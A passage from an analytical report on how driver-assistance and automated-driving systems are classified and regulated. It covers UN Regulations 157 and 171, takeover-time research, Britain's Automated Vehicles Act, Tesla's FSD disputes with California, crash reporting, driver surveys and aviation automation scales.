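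Two inspectors who put the same driver in the same car and had them stare at their lap should record nearly the same times, but those times measure only gaze. A look at the road can count as re-engagement after as little as 200 milliseconds, so a driver might try to read messages and glance up every few seconds. Regulation 171 requires the maker to have a strategy against repeated short glances away from the road, but largely leaves the design to the maker. It also states that current systems cannot directly detect "cognitive disengagement", so a driver who looks at the road while daydreaming can pass as engaged.

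### Regulation 157 and the transition demand

Under *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023), the activated system performs the driving task and must manage all situations, including failures. It may operate only on roads where pedestrians and cyclists are prohibited and a physical barrier separates opposing traffic. The original version limited the system to 60 km/h, but the version in force since January 2023 allows up to 130 km/h.

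The driver has to stay in the seat, with the belt fastened, and be available to take over. To count the driver as available, the system must have detected at least two separate signs in the last 30 seconds, such as blinking, deliberate movement of the head or body, or use of the car's controls. A driver absorbed in a film would pass this test, which is the correct result for Level 3.

The system issues a transition demand when the driver must take over, which may be because of a motorway exit, missing lane markings, a load falling from a truck, a failure, or a driver who has unbuckled. Any film on the car's own display must stop at once. The warning escalates within 4 seconds, and the car keeps driving in the meantime. If the driver does not respond, the car begins a "minimum risk manoeuvre", normally at least 10 seconds after the demand. It switches on the hazard lights and brakes to a stop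 in the safest place it can reach, which may be its own lane.

For an event the car knows about in advance, such as an exit, the demand must come early enough for the whole sequence to finish before the car gets there. At a steady 130 km/h, the car travels 361 metres in 10 seconds. Braking to a stop at 4 metres per second squared, the most the rule normally allows in this manoeuvre, takes another 163 metres. The car must therefore issue the demand at least about 525 metres before the exit.

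| | Regulation 171 | Regulation 157 |
|---|---|---|
| Driver's duty | Watch continuously | Be available to take over |
| What the car checks | Hands and gaze | Seat, belt and two signs of availability |
| First warning | After 5 seconds of looking away | As soon as the system finds the driver unavailable |
| Car begins to stop itself | No later than 10 seconds after the first escalated warning | Normally no earlier than 10 seconds after the transition demand |
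| Afterwards | Unavailable until restart after repeated stops | Unavailable until restart after any such stop |

Both regulations set a ten-second limit. For assisted cars it is a maximum, because a car with an inattentive driver lacks part of what it needs to drive safely, and delay is dangerous. An automated car can carry on by itself, so the danger is a hurried handover and the ten seconds are a minimum. The difference is large when a driver falls asleep. Under Regulation 157, the system might take 30 seconds to find the driver unavailable, warn for 15 and then wait 10 more after the transition demand, a total of 55 seconds, or almost 2 kilometres at 130 km/h.

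These rules would distinguish between the two identical cars described in the discussion of J3016. Car A, whose manual requires the driver to watch the road, would need equipment that detects when the driver looks away. Car B would need to be able to stop itself if the driver didn't respond to an alarm. A tester without either manual could look down for ten seconds and learn from the car's reaction which approval its maker had sought. The test would not show how many hazards either system misses.

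Regulation 157 also partly addresses Koopman's complaint about mechanical failures. It lists a sudden loss of tyre pressure, which J3016 leaves the user to handle, as a "severe vehicle failure" and allows the car to begin its minimum risk manoeuvre immediately. However, if such a failure leaves the system unable to meet the other requirements, the regulation requires only that it aim for a safe handover, so a user may still have to take over a car that has lost a wheel.

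### Whether drivers can take over in time

Zhang, de Winter, Varotto and colleagues (2019), in *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving*, pooled 129 studies of drivers resuming control, most of them in simulators. In a typical experiment, the car drives itself until an alarm or a hazard prompts the participant to intervene. Take-over time runs from that prompt until the participant first steers, brakes or otherwise takes control. Zhang and colleagues compared conditions within and across studies and fitted a statistical model.

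The collected mean takeover times averaged about 2.7 seconds but ranged from 0.7 to nearly 20. Drivers were slower when they held a device or were doing another visual task. They were faster in urgent situations, after an alert they could hear or feel, and when they had already done a takeover in the same experiment.

An average of 2.7 seconds doesn't show that ten seconds is enough, because a safety rule has to deal with the slowest drivers and an average reveals little about them. If one driver in a thousand needed more than ten seconds, a million transition demands would lead to about a thousand cars stopping themselves. The practice effect is another reason for caution, because a study participant may get several transition demands in an hour, while an owner may go months without one.

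Urgency also complicates the comparison, because people tend to take longer when they have more time. Eriksson and Stanton (2017), in *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles*, asked 26 drivers in a simulator to resume control when nothing dangerous was happening. The drivers took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds. A car built to Regulation 157 would have started braking before some of them took over.

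The regulation can tolerate slow responses because it relies on the car being able to stop acceptably when a driver doesn't respond within ten seconds. The car then stops, possibly in a live motorway lane, which is a hazard, but a different one from a moving car that nobody is driving.

Fast responses may be more troubling than slow ones. Takeover time ends at the driver's first input, so a takeover can be fast and still be bad. For example, a driver can take the wheel within two seconds without having noticed a motorcycle alongside. Determining whether ten seconds is enough would also require measuring how well people drive in the following half-minute and deciding what standard of driving is acceptable.

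### Drive Pilot

Mercedes-Benz's Drive Pilot was the first system to go through this process. Germany's Federal Motor Transport Authority approved it under Regulation 157 in December 2021, and Mercedes began selling it in Germany in May 2022 on the S-Class and the electric EQS. It worked at up to 60 km/h on suitable stretches of motorway, in daylight and reasonable weather, which largely confined it to traffic jams. Nevada and California cleared a version limited to 40 mph in 2023.

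In December 2024, the German authority approved a faster version of Mercedes's system that could reach 95 km/h, provided it stayed in the right-hand lane behind another vehicle at that speed. The UN limit had been 130 km/h for almost two years by then, but a manufacturer must declare a maximum speed and demonstrate that the system is safe up to it. Mercedes had not yet done so for any speed above 95 km/h.

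In January 2026, the German newspaper Handelsblatt reported that Mercedes was leaving Drive Pilot out of the revised S-Class because of weak demand and high costs. This suggests that drivers will not pay much to look away from the road in a few kinds of traffic, especially if a cheaper Level 2 system steers for them almost everywhere else. The approval concerned safety, so weak demand and high costs do not count against it.

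### Assistance approaches the boundary

Level 2 systems have gained more freedom. Regulation 171 distinguishes manoeuvres that the driver commands, those that the system proposes and the driver confirms, and those that the system starts by itself after giving notice. The last two correspond closely to approval and veto, levels 5 and 6 on Sheridan and Verplank's ladder. The original text left most of the rules for system-initiated manoeuvres blank, but it did say that the driver should, where possible, get at least 3 seconds' notice, which could leave only a few seconds to veto a manoeuvre.

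The first series of amendments filled that gap. GlobalAutoRegs (2024), a website that tracks vehicle rulemaking, lists the series as adopted, with provisions for system-initiated manoeuvres and for skipping "hands-on" requests. Amendments to the regulation became binding on 26 September 2025, according to a United Nations notice (2025). A second series followed in June 2026.

Some governments were uneasy about the pace of the amendments. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADAS task force status report to GRVA* (2026) includes the record of a January meeting of GRVA, the UN working party on automated vehicles. Norway's representative welcomed better driver monitoring but warned that more hands-off driving and more system-initiated manoeuvres might bring assistance too close to automated driving. China's representative asked for evidence that the earlier versions had been safe enough. The chair of the task force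 replied that each series of amendments added new uses and was not meant to correct safety problems. The reply explains why the amendments were so frequent but doesn't provide evidence of safety.

Norway's concern seems justified. An assisted driver who holds the wheel and confirms every lane change is doing things that a passenger does not. When the driver does neither, the only observable difference is where they look. The legal boundary hasn't moved, but it now depends much more on the gaze detector.

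### Britain's self-driving test

Britain's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* defines self-driving without using the SAE levels. A vehicle passes the "self-driving test" if it was designed or adapted with the intention that a feature would let it travel autonomously, and it can do so safely and legally. It travels autonomously when equipment rather than a person controls its motion and nobody is monitoring the vehicle or its surroundings "with a view to immediate intervention in the driving of the vehicle".

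The first condition concerns who controls the vehicle and the second who monitors it. A Level 2 car used as its maker intends can meet the first but never the second. Read literally, though, the definition depends on what people actually do, whereas J3016 classifies by design. A Level 2 car whose driver is absorbed in a phone therefore meets the definition of travelling autonomously, because equipment controls it and nobody is monitoring it. It still fails the self-driving test, because its maker did not design it to travel autonomously and it cannot do so safely.

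J3016 and the Act also treat prototypes differently. A Level 4 design on trial with a supervising employee is still Level 4 under J3016, but under the Act it is not travelling autonomously. The employee's presence doesn't determine whether the car could pass the Act's self-driving test, because the test concerns what the car can do when nobody is monitoring it.

How the definition applies depends largely on the meaning of "immediate". A passenger looking out of the window does not intend to intervene, and a person waiting for a transition demand need not be watching at all. Remote staff are harder to classify. The Act allows for journeys with nobody in charge on board, where a licensed operator is expected to have general responsibility for detecting and responding to problems. An employee who reads status messages from fifty vehicles is not monitoring any of them with a view to immediate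 intervention, but one who watches live video from a single vehicle with a finger on a stop button probably is. The definition sets no time limit, so two assessors could disagree about an employee who watches three vehicles and needs five seconds to stop one.

The Secretary of State decides whether a vehicle passes. The decision covers a particular feature in stated locations and circumstances, so a car might pass on motorways and fail in towns. The maker's intention is necessary but not sufficient. Car A would fail however well it drove, because its maker intends the driver to watch. Car B would meet the intention requirement, but its maker would still have to persuade the Secretary of State that it was safe.

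The Act defines "safely" as to an "acceptably safe standard" and "legally" as with an "acceptably low risk" of a traffic infraction. To guide this judgement, the Secretary of State must prepare a statement of safety principles and put it to both Houses of Parliament. The principles must aim for safety at least equal to that of "careful and competent human drivers", and for safer roads overall. The Act does not set an accident rate for such drivers or specify whether to compare deaths, injuries or collisions.

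### The user-in-charge

While the self-driving feature is engaged, the "user-in-charge" is the person in an authorised car who is in a position to control it but is not doing so. The user-in-charge commits no offence through the way the car drives, so they are not to blame if it runs a red light. They remain responsible for matters such as unpaid tolls and for their own condition and qualifications, so they cannot be drunk or unlicensed.

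This immunity ends when the period for answering a transition demand runs out. A user who has slept through the alarm can then be liable as a driver, unless the offence results from the car's failure to meet its requirement to deal safely with an unresponsive user. Criminal liability in Britain can therefore depend on takeover time, and the user normally has to prove that the period had not ended.

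The *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* obliges ministers to set requirements designed to give the user enough time to prepare to take control and then take it. It does not adopt the UN's ten seconds. Ministers must also ensure that anyone who might legally be in charge can perceive the demand to take control, with particular regard to people with disabilities. A deaf driver, for example, might not hear an alarm that is loud enough for most drivers. Experiments can inform both requirements, but someone still has to decide what share of drivers the period should be long enough for.

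None of Part 1 of the *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* appears to be in force yet. The government's online text marks it all as "Prospective", the label for provisions not yet in force, though according to the website, revised legislation may not be fully up to date. Ministers also cannot authorise a vehicle until the statement of safety principles has taken effect. In June 2025, the Department for Transport said it planned to implement the full Act in the second half of 2027, with small pilots of driverless passenger services from spring 2026.

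### What an authority can measure and what it must judge

Regulation 171 sorts its requirements by how an authority can verify them. The system must meet requirements worded "the system shall" in every relevant test. It may sometimes fall short of those worded "shall aim to", such as avoiding a collision it has detected. The authority checks requirements worded "shall be designed to" by examining the design, because they are hard to verify from performance.

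Warning times, braking rates, seat sensors and lockouts belong mostly to the first group, and two competent laboratories should agree about them. They are less likely to agree on whether a collision was "reasonably foreseeable and preventable", the standard in Regulation 157, or on what a competent and careful driver would have done. More timed tests will not settle those questions, which determine whether a driver may safely look away.

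None of these legal texts gives a measured rate of agreement between authorities, so any claim here about how consistently they judge rests on argument. Disagreement is also hard to observe because countries recognize one another's approvals under the 1958 agreement. A second authority has little reason to repeat the first one's assessment, so a car sold in twenty countries may have been assessed by only one set of assessors.

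The UN's newest rules rely more on judgement. In June 2026, its vehicle regulations forum adopted the first global rules for automated driving systems in general. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) says such a system must drive at least as well as a competent human. The maker must have an audited safety management system, record safety data and monitor performance after sale. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) adds that the maker must present a safety case, a documented argument that the system can perform the whole driving task, supported by virtual, track and road tests. This approach suits a technology that varies too much for one list of manoeuvres, but it requires the authority to assess an argument, whereas under Regulation 157 it can often check a number.

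The forum adopted identical rules under two agreements. One is a UN regulation under the 1958 agreement, which GlobalAutoRegs (2026) lists as number 185. The other is a global technical regulation, which countries have to write into their own law before it binds a carmaker. Regulation 185 seems to be taking longer to enter into force than the month or so that UN News expected. The United Nations (2026) notified governments of the draft only on 30 July, and they can still object or decline to apply it. François Guichard, the secretary of GRVA, said in CTV News' *First global rules adopted for self driving cars* that he expected the rules to take effect in January 2027 and that a few manufacturers were already preparing to use them.

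## Tesla's driving systems as regulators and drivers classify them

American carmakers certify their own vehicles against federal safety standards, so a driving feature can go on sale without the prior approval that UN regulations require. The SAE level still matters because some states regulate cars at Level 3 and above. California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) requires a permit to test or deploy an "autonomous vehicle", a category that starts at Level 3. A carmaker that declares its system Level 2 doesn't need the permit, and the DMV has to decide whether to accept the declaration.

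Tesla's Autopilot package kept the car in its lane and at a safe distance from the car ahead. Full Self-Driving (FSD), which cost an extra $10,000 in 2021, added driving on city streets. FSD is hard to classify because Tesla told customers that it had designed the system to drive without them, but told the DMV that the system would continue to need a driver.

### What Tesla told California

In March 2021, PlainSite, a website that publishes legal documents, released a year of letters between Tesla's lawyers and the DMV. Axios' *Tesla says "Full Self-Driving" software doesn't actually make cars autonomous* (2021) quotes one from November 2020, in which Tesla listed things the test version of FSD could not recognize or respond to, including road debris, emergency vehicles, construction zones, bad weather and unmapped roads. In J3016's terms, the system did only part of the object and event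 detection and response, as Level 2 systems do.

The Deep Dive, a financial news site, quotes Tesla's lawyer Eric Williams as writing in December 2020 that the company did not expect changes that would shift responsibility for the whole driving task to the system. The final release of City Streets, the part of FSD that drives in towns, would therefore still be Level 2.

The California DMV also questioned Tesla's engineers in a call on 9 March 2021, and released its notes in response to a public records request (California DMV, 2021). The pilot then had 824 cars, 753 driven by employees and 71 by others, and Tesla was about to double the number. Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, had been telling the public to expect Level 5 capability by the end of the year. CJ Moore of Tesla told the department that Musk's claim "does not match engineering reality" and that Tesla was at Level 2.

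Tesla also said that driver interventions would have to fall to about one every one or two million miles before it could move to a higher level. This is a sensible engineering goal, but J3016 sets no such number. The pilot was also far too small to apply the threshold. Its cars had driven about 153,000 miles with the feature, whereas showing a rate below one intervention per million miles with 95% confidence would take about three million miles with no interventions.

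In a follow-up letter of 21 April 2021, the DMV recorded that Tesla had again called City Streets a Level 2 feature, "notwithstanding other public messaging", and that Tesla would seek permits if it developed anything at Level 3 or above. The letter contains no plan for checking the feature's level independently.

### The argument for Level 4

Koopman and William Widen, a law professor at the University of Miami, argued in JURIST's *Do Tesla FSD Beta Releases Violate Public Road Testing Regulations?* (2021) that the department should not have accepted this. They started from the design-intent rule, under which a Level 4 prototype remains Level 4 while a test driver supervises it. The classification therefore depended on the product Tesla meant to build, which they identified from Tesla's website.

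Tesla's website described the system as designed for short and long trips "with no action required by the person in the driver's seat". Widen and Koopman matched the description to the definition of Level 4 phrase by phrase. They took whole trips to mean that the system drove continuously, and "almost all circumstances" to be its operational design domain. If the person in the seat had to do nothing, the system had to perform the entire driving task, including the fallback. Tesla also called its customers "beta testers" and chose which of them got access, as a company would when testing an unfinished product.

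If Tesla meant customers to handle the fallback, the feature would drop to Level 3, but California would still regulate it. California allowed only a manufacturer's employees, contractors and designees to test autonomous vehicles on public roads, and on Widen and Koopman's reading a customer in their own car was none of these. Tesla would therefore have been deploying autonomous vehicles, apparently without applying for the required permit. Widen and Koopman's longer paper, *Autonomous Vehicle Regulation, Does Tesla's Full Self-Driving Beta Release Comply with Law?*, urged state transport departments to classify the release as Level 3 or 4.

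The word "future" leaves the classification unclear. On the same web page, Tesla said that unsupervised use would come later and would depend on regulatory approval and reliability far beyond a human driver's. The page could therefore be describing either one Level 4 feature still being tested or a Level 2 feature that a different, driverless one would eventually replace. The design-intent rule doesn't help much because it depends on knowing which product the maker intends. Software updates make classification harder, since a car can receive the later product overnight without a hardware change.

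Widen and Koopman also said they had found no unambiguous statement by Tesla to the DMV that the beta was at Level 2. This seems too strong, because the DMV's notes and its April letter both record Tesla saying that it was, although these are the department's account and not Tesla's own writing. Their point about the December promise of a "final release" is better. Tesla could have kept FSD in beta indefinitely and offered it to nearly every owner without ever reaching the release the promise was about.

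Five years later, each side has been partly right. Tesla dropped the word "beta" and now sells customers "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)", which needs a driver, as the December letter predicted. Tesla also runs driverless taxis in Texas, and driverless operation was always its stated goal.

### How the authorities answered

The DMV continued to treat FSD as Level 2. Los Angeles Times' *The DMV said it would investigate Tesla over self-driving claims. Then, crickets* (2022) reported that the department's director, Steve Gordon, told a state senator in a January 2022 letter that FSD fell outside its rules because it required a human operator. But every prototype with a safety driver also requires one. Waymo, Zoox and others were testing such cars in California at the time with trained drivers, and had to report crashes and "disengagements", the moments when a person had to take over. In the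 March call, Moore had also used the word "disengagements" for the failures and deactivations that Tesla was logging for itself.

The department's definition of an autonomous vehicle provides a somewhat better defence. Land Line, a trucking magazine, quotes it as requiring both technology at Level 3, 4 or 5 and the capability to drive without a person's active control or monitoring. FSD plainly lacked that capability in 2021, whatever Tesla intended for it. But if the department applied this second condition literally, it would have to exempt any rival's prototype that could not yet drive itself, and those prototypes most need supervision.

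The DMV had cited technical advice from a research group at the University of California, Berkeley. Steven Shladover, an engineer in the group, told the Los Angeles Times that the group had given no legal advice and that Tesla had made clear its design intent was autonomous driving. The DMV had reached the opposite conclusion about Tesla's intent for the same feature.

Gordon had told the senator that the department would revisit its position. Hawkins's *California is ‘revisiting’ Tesla’s Full Self-Driving beta in light of ‘dangerous’ videos* linked this change to safety concerns about the software. Later in 2022, Tesla demonstrated FSD to officials and three outside advisers. According to Transport Topics' *Tesla Gives Demo to California DMV Probing Self-Driving Claims*, at least two of the advisers had publicly criticized FSD, and Tesla questioned whether they should be there. Tesla had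 a fair point, since an assessor who has already announced a conclusion is a poor independent rater, but the DMV's other source was Tesla itself, which was not independent either.

In December 2025, the DMV still described FSD as driver assistance and said that cars with it "cannot now" operate as autonomous vehicles. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety agency, classifies the version that customers drive the same way. In a letter to Tesla about an investigation, NHTSA called every version of FSD, both Beta and Supervised, a "partial automation system". Both agencies had the same declaration from Tesla, which weakens their agreement as evidence of reliable classification.

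### Austin and the San Francisco Bay Area

Tesla also began carrying paying passengers in Austin in the summer of 2025, and it runs a second service around San Francisco. The cars look alike, but the arrangements for the employee have differed between the cities and changed over time.

| | Austin, January 2026 | Austin, Cybercabs since September 2026 | Bay Area, autumn 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where the employee sits | Front passenger seat | Nobody on board | Driver's seat |
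| What the employee must do | Watch, and stop the car if necessary | Nothing in the car | Watch, and take over at once |
| Wheel and pedals | In front of an empty seat | None | In front of the employee |
| Assisted or delegated, by the monitoring test | Assisted | Delegated, unless remote staff watch continuously | Assisted |

The middle column comes from a fast-growing service. Formosa Deportiva's *Teslas Cybercab had a rocky first month in Austin* (2026) describes the Cybercab as a two-seater without a steering wheel, pedals or mirrors, and reports that it began taking passengers on 3 September. Texas had authorized 45 Cybercabs for commercial use at launch and 169 a month later. It had also authorized 420 Tesla Model Ys with an automated driving system that private buyers cannot yet get.

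In the Bay Area, every Tesla robotaxi still has a safety driver behind the wheel, according to Understanding Robots' *Tesla is finally scaling up driverless robotaxi service*. Tesla already held a California DMV permit in 2021 to test autonomous vehicles with a driver. In March 2025, the state's Public Utilities Commission gave it a charter permit, which lets a company carry passengers in cars that people drive. That permit doesn't authorize driverless rides, so a passenger in San Francisco is legally in something closer to a chauffeured car with driver assistance.

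A Cybercab and a Bay Area car operate differently, however they are described. If the Cybercab fails to detect a cyclist, nobody inside can brake. In the Bay Area car, an employee should be watching with a foot near the pedal.

In January 2026, each car in Tesla's Bay Area and Austin services carried an employee whose job was to watch the road and intervene. The Austin employee sat in the passenger seat, where stopping a car is easier than steering it, and so had fewer ways to intervene. That is a reason to think the Austin service was riskier, but it doesn't make the service delegated. Neither car would have been travelling autonomously under the British definition either. Yet Tesla presented the Austin cars as robotaxis with a monitor on board, while California law treated the Bay Area cars as driven by a person.

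California can also classify two cars differently when both have a trained employee at the wheel. A Waymo prototype counts as an autonomous vehicle under test, while a Tesla carrying passengers can count as a car with driver assistance. The two employees do the same work, but the legal classification depends on what each company says it is developing and which permit it uses.

Passengers are badly placed to notice any of this. An Understanding Robots article describes three Waymo rides, one Zoox ride and one Tesla ride in San Francisco, all close to flawless. It treats them as weak evidence because human drivers go tens of thousands of miles between serious crashes, and because a car performs more smoothly when a person can intervene. Waymo's claim to drive without supervision rests on more than 270 million driverless miles, a kind of evidence that a supervised service cannot produce however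 long it runs.

Remote staff make Tesla's driverless cars in Austin harder to classify. SB 1246, a California law that takes effect in July 2028 and won't apply in Texas, distinguishes remote drivers from remote assistants, much as J3016 does. It requires remote drivers to be based in the United States and hold an American licence. Infobae's *Multas para los robotaxis que entorpezcan emergencias por más de 30 minutos* (2026) reports that Tesla says it has staff who can drive its cars remotely, while Waymo uses remote assistance. A driverless Tesla in Austin counts as delegated operation whether it relies on a remote person for its fallback or can stop safely alone. It would count as assisted only if a remote person watched its cameras the whole time, ready to brake.

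### What the label does to crash reports

Since June 2021, a standing order from NHTSA has required companies to report certain crashes. It separates crashes of vehicles with an automated driving system (SAE Levels 3 to 5) from crashes of cars with Level 2 assistance. A crash counts if the system was in use at any time in the 30 seconds before it, so a company can't avoid a report because the system switched itself off just before impact.

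Tesla has reported crashes of its Austin robotaxis as automated driving since July 2025, when an employee was still riding in the front, which is consistent with the design-intent rule. Crashes involving FSD (Supervised) belong in the Level 2 data, and so would a crash of a Bay Area taxi whose driver was using it. Similar crashes of two Teslas, each with an employee watching the road, could therefore appear in different federal tables.

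The two sets also have different reporting thresholds. Under the version of the order that took effect in June 2025, a company must report an automated vehicle's crash if the damage exceeds about $1,000. A Level 2 crash is reportable only if it is more serious, for example if it kills someone, sends someone to hospital, sets off an airbag or involves a pedestrian or cyclist. A robotaxi's scrape with a parked van in Austin is therefore reportable, but the same scrape in San Francisco, where the car is classed as Level 2, probably isn't.

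Counting reports would therefore make Austin's service look worse than the Bay Area's even if the cars drove equally well. Limiting the comparison to crashes with an injury or an airbag deployment would remove much of the bias, but it would leave few crashes to compare. The Bay Area's drivers would also still have prevented some crashes that nobody in Austin could have.

Separately from the crash reports, NHTSA has opened an inquiry into whether the Cybercab meets federal vehicle standards. It asked Tesla for answers by 30 September 2026, then extended the deadline. The inquiry does not decide the vehicle's SAE level.

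### The case over the names

The DMV accepted Tesla's Level 2 classification but at the same time was pursuing the company for describing its systems differently to customers. It opened an investigation in May 2021. TimesLIVE (2024) dates the DMV's accusations to July 2022, though the department's own releases give November 2023. Administrative judge Juliet Cox refused to dismiss the case in June 2024, and the hearing took place over five days in July 2025.

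On 16 December 2025, the California DMV adopted the judge's conclusion that the terms "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving Capability" were misleading and broke state law (*DMV Finds Tesla Violated California State Law*, 2025). The judge had proposed suspending Tesla's licences to manufacture and to sell cars for 30 days each. The DMV permanently stayed the manufacturing suspension and gave Tesla 60 days to deal with the name Autopilot before the sales suspension would begin.

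Tesla complied in time, and neither licence was suspended. It had already added "(Supervised)" to the name Full Self-Driving, and California DMV's *Tesla Takes Corrective Action to Avoid DMV Suspension* (2026) confirmed on 17 February that the company had stopped using "Autopilot" in its California marketing. Electrek (2026) reported that Tesla had gone further in January by discontinuing Autopilot as a separate product in the United States and Canada, and noted that this also steered owners toward paying for Full Self-Driving.

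Tesla also sued in the Superior Court of California to overturn the decision, according to heise online's *Tesla sues California agency over FSD false advertising ruling*. In its filing of 13 February 2026, quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *Tesla pushes back against California's regulators* (2026), Tesla argued that nobody could buy or use either feature without seeing "clear and repeated statements" that the car was not autonomous. It wants the right to use both names again.

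The case centred on a sentence Widen and Koopman had relied on, about trips with no action required from the person in the driver's seat. They had treated it as a sincere statement of design intent, which would make FSD Level 4 and require a permit, whereas the DMV treated it as a claim about what the cars could do, which was misleading because they couldn't. Widen and Koopman had already written that if Tesla denied intending Level 4, its message to customers was misleading.

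The two readings are compatible. Under J3016, a Level 4 design can drive badly, so Tesla could have intended to build a driverless car and also misled people about its progress. The DMV acted only on the second possibility, which was easier to prove because a department can establish what a car does now more readily than what its maker intended. The case therefore never tested the classification, and a finding that a name misleads buyers does not change the level the maker declared.

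A separate consumer case shows how hard it is to prove what buyers understood. In October 2026 a federal appeals court decertified the classes in a lawsuit over Tesla's self-driving claims. Law360's *9th Circ. Decertifies Tesla 'Full Self-Driving' False Ad Classes* reports that the court found no proof that all the class members had seen the same statement about the cars' hardware on Tesla's website.

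### Drivers as assessors

In 2019 the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American insurers, published a survey on whether names such as Autopilot mislead drivers. Researchers asked more than 2,000 drivers about five Level 2 systems, assigning each driver two at random. The drivers saw only each system's name, without the carmaker or any description, and said which activities they thought would be safe while the system was on.

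Forty-eight percent of the drivers thought it would be safe to take their hands off the wheel with Autopilot, compared with 33% or fewer for each of the other four names, which included Super Cruise and Nissan's ProPILOT Assist. About 6% thought a nap would be safe with Autopilot, compared with about 3% for the others. The drivers had only the names to go on, so the differences must come from the names and what people had heard about them, and many will have recognized Autopilot from the news.

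The question about hands is a poor measure of how people understand the boundary, because some Level 2 systems allow drivers to take their hands off the wheel. The question about napping is a better one, because drivers may not sleep at Level 2 or Level 3. The great majority answered it correctly for every system, including Autopilot.

European research points the same way. *A Taxonomic Odyssey* (Kim, Novakazi and colleagues, 2026) reports that Harms and colleagues (2021) found drivers felt less responsible for driving safely when a system's name contained "auto" or "automatic" than when it contained "assist" or "assistant". Feeling less responsible would make looking away easier, though it isn't the same as believing that looking away is allowed.

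The same research found that 92% of European consumers thought they could already buy a self-driving car from many brands, at a time when no Level 3 car was on sale in Europe. This looks like widespread misunderstanding, though some of it may be a difference in vocabulary. A person who judges by who acts rather than by who monitors can call a car "self-driving" because it steers itself, and still know that they have to watch it.

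Kim and colleagues held a three-hour workshop with seven experts from universities, public bodies and the car industry, and looked at owners' manuals and press coverage. Consumers did not take part, so the study can't show how common misunderstanding is, but it does gather evidence that the problem extends beyond consumers. Parker and colleagues (2023) found that research describes automation so inconsistently that other researchers might not be able to tell which level a study had used. Seppelt and colleagues (2019) looked for clearer terms and found acceptable ones for the two ends of the scale, but none that worked best for Levels 2, 3 and 4.

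### Misreading the boundary or ignoring it

People who know only a system's name can misunderstand the boundary, but to find out whether drivers ignore it, a study has to ask owners. In 2022 the IIHS published a survey of regular users of three systems, with roughly 200 users for each. It found that 53% of Super Cruise users, 42% of Autopilot users and 12% of ProPILOT Assist users were comfortable treating their cars as self-driving.

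These differences are too large to be chance, but the name can't be the main reason for them. The name "Super Cruise" doesn't contain "auto" and did better than "Autopilot" in the survey of names, yet Super Cruise users were the most relaxed. A more likely reason is that Super Cruise lets drivers take their hands off the wheel for long stretches, while ProPILOT Assist, in most versions then on the road, repeatedly prompted drivers to put their hands back on it. The people who buy a Cadillac, a Tesla and a Nissan also differ, and a survey of owners can't separate the effect of those differences from the effect of the system.

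These users agreed poorly as assessors. Two randomly chosen Super Cruise users would agree about half the time on whether they were comfortable treating the car as self-driving, compared with about 79% of the time for two ProPILOT Assist users. These rates are not kappa values, because each user rated only their own car and was asked about comfort, not levels. They suggest that people who use a Level 2 system every week can be more divided over it than the agencies that regulate it.

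The survey also gives some reason to think that many owners knew the rule. About four in ten users of Super Cruise and Autopilot said the system had at some point switched off during a drive and refused to come back on, which is how these cars respond to a driver who keeps ignoring warnings. A driver who had experienced this would find it hard to still believe that the car doesn't need watching. Users of all three systems said they were more likely to do other things while driving with the system on than with it off.

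A later IIHS study, published in 2024, recorded what drivers did instead of asking them. Fourteen people who were new to Autopilot drove a Tesla Model 3 for a month and covered more than 12,000 miles with the system on. They set off 3,858 attention warnings, about one every three miles. Fourteen people are too few to represent Tesla's customers, and many of the warnings came when a driver had a hand on the wheel but wasn't turning it enough for the sensor to detect. Still, these drivers were reminded often that they had to pay attention.

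The evidence therefore suggests that people who have only heard of a system misunderstand it, while those who use one come closer to knowing what it requires of them and discounting it. The second finding is less certain because none of these studies asked the same drivers both what the manual required and what they did on the road. The phrase "comfortable treating the car as self-driving" could also describe either a false belief or a habit.

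Tesla's defence in the naming case fits the owners better than the DMV's theory does, because they had seen the statements. That offers little reassurance if they looked away from the road anyway. Renaming Autopilot can help a buyer in a showroom, but a camera that detects when the driver looks down is likely to do more for an owner who knows the rule and has stopped following it.

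## Cockpit and air traffic functions on the older automation scales

In 2012, Luca Save and Beatrice Feuerberg published the Level of Automation Taxonomy, which has a separate scale for each of the four stages described by Parasuraman and colleagues, whereas the driving schemes give each feature a single level. The taxonomy came out of SESAR, the European programme for modernizing air traffic management, where a project team needed a way to compare tools for pilots with tools for controllers.

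### Where initiative passes to the machine

*Not all or nothing, not all the same* (Save, 2014) found that Sheridan and Verplank's ten levels mostly concerned choosing an action and needed a lot of adapting to work for the other stages. Its final scale, based on theoretical work and an analysis of 26 automated functions in the cockpit and on the ground, has five levels for acquiring information, five for analysing it, six for deciding and eight for acting. Each set sits above a manual level 0. Deciding and acting have more levels because a shorter scale was not specific enough. Level 1 is always a simple aid such as a paper strip, and automation proper starts at level 2.

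*Guidance Material for HP Automation Support* (Save, Tomasello and colleagues, 2013) gives the full definitions. The definitions do not mark a boundary between assistance and delegation, but at some point on each scale the machine stops waiting for the person's request, settings or choice.

| Stage | Last level at which the person has the initiative | First level at which the machine has it |
|---|---|---|
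| A: acquiring information | A3: filters by the user's settings | A4: filters by criteria the designers fixed |
| B: analysing information | B3: analyses when the user asks | B4: analyses unasked, using limits the user set |
| C: deciding | C3: offers options, and the person picks one or asks for more | C4: decides, and informs the person |
| D: acting | D4: runs a sequence after the person starts it | D5: starts the sequence itself |

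The points at C4 and D5 are clear from the wording. The other two are more debatable, because an assessor could reasonably say that a machine working within the user's limits at B4 is still following the user's lead.

The action scale also combines who starts the sequence with what the person can do once it is running. At D4 the person can only interrupt the machine. At D5 the machine starts by itself, but the person can modify the sequence as well as interrupt it. D5 therefore ranks higher than D4, even though it leaves the person more control over a running sequence. At D6 the person can again only interrupt, at D7 there are few chances to do so, and at D8 there are none until the machine has finished.

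These definitions describe what a person can monitor but don't mention any duty to monitor it. An assessor could place a function correctly on all four scales and still not know whether anyone is required to monitor it.

Save and colleagues concede that the boundaries between the stages are "rather blurred". For example, a machine that gives a pilot exact manoeuvring instructions is both making a decision and guiding an action. Four separate codes are also awkward for planning. The SESAR Joint Undertaking's *Automation roadmap* instead sets single-number targets, such as level 2 for European air traffic management by 2035.

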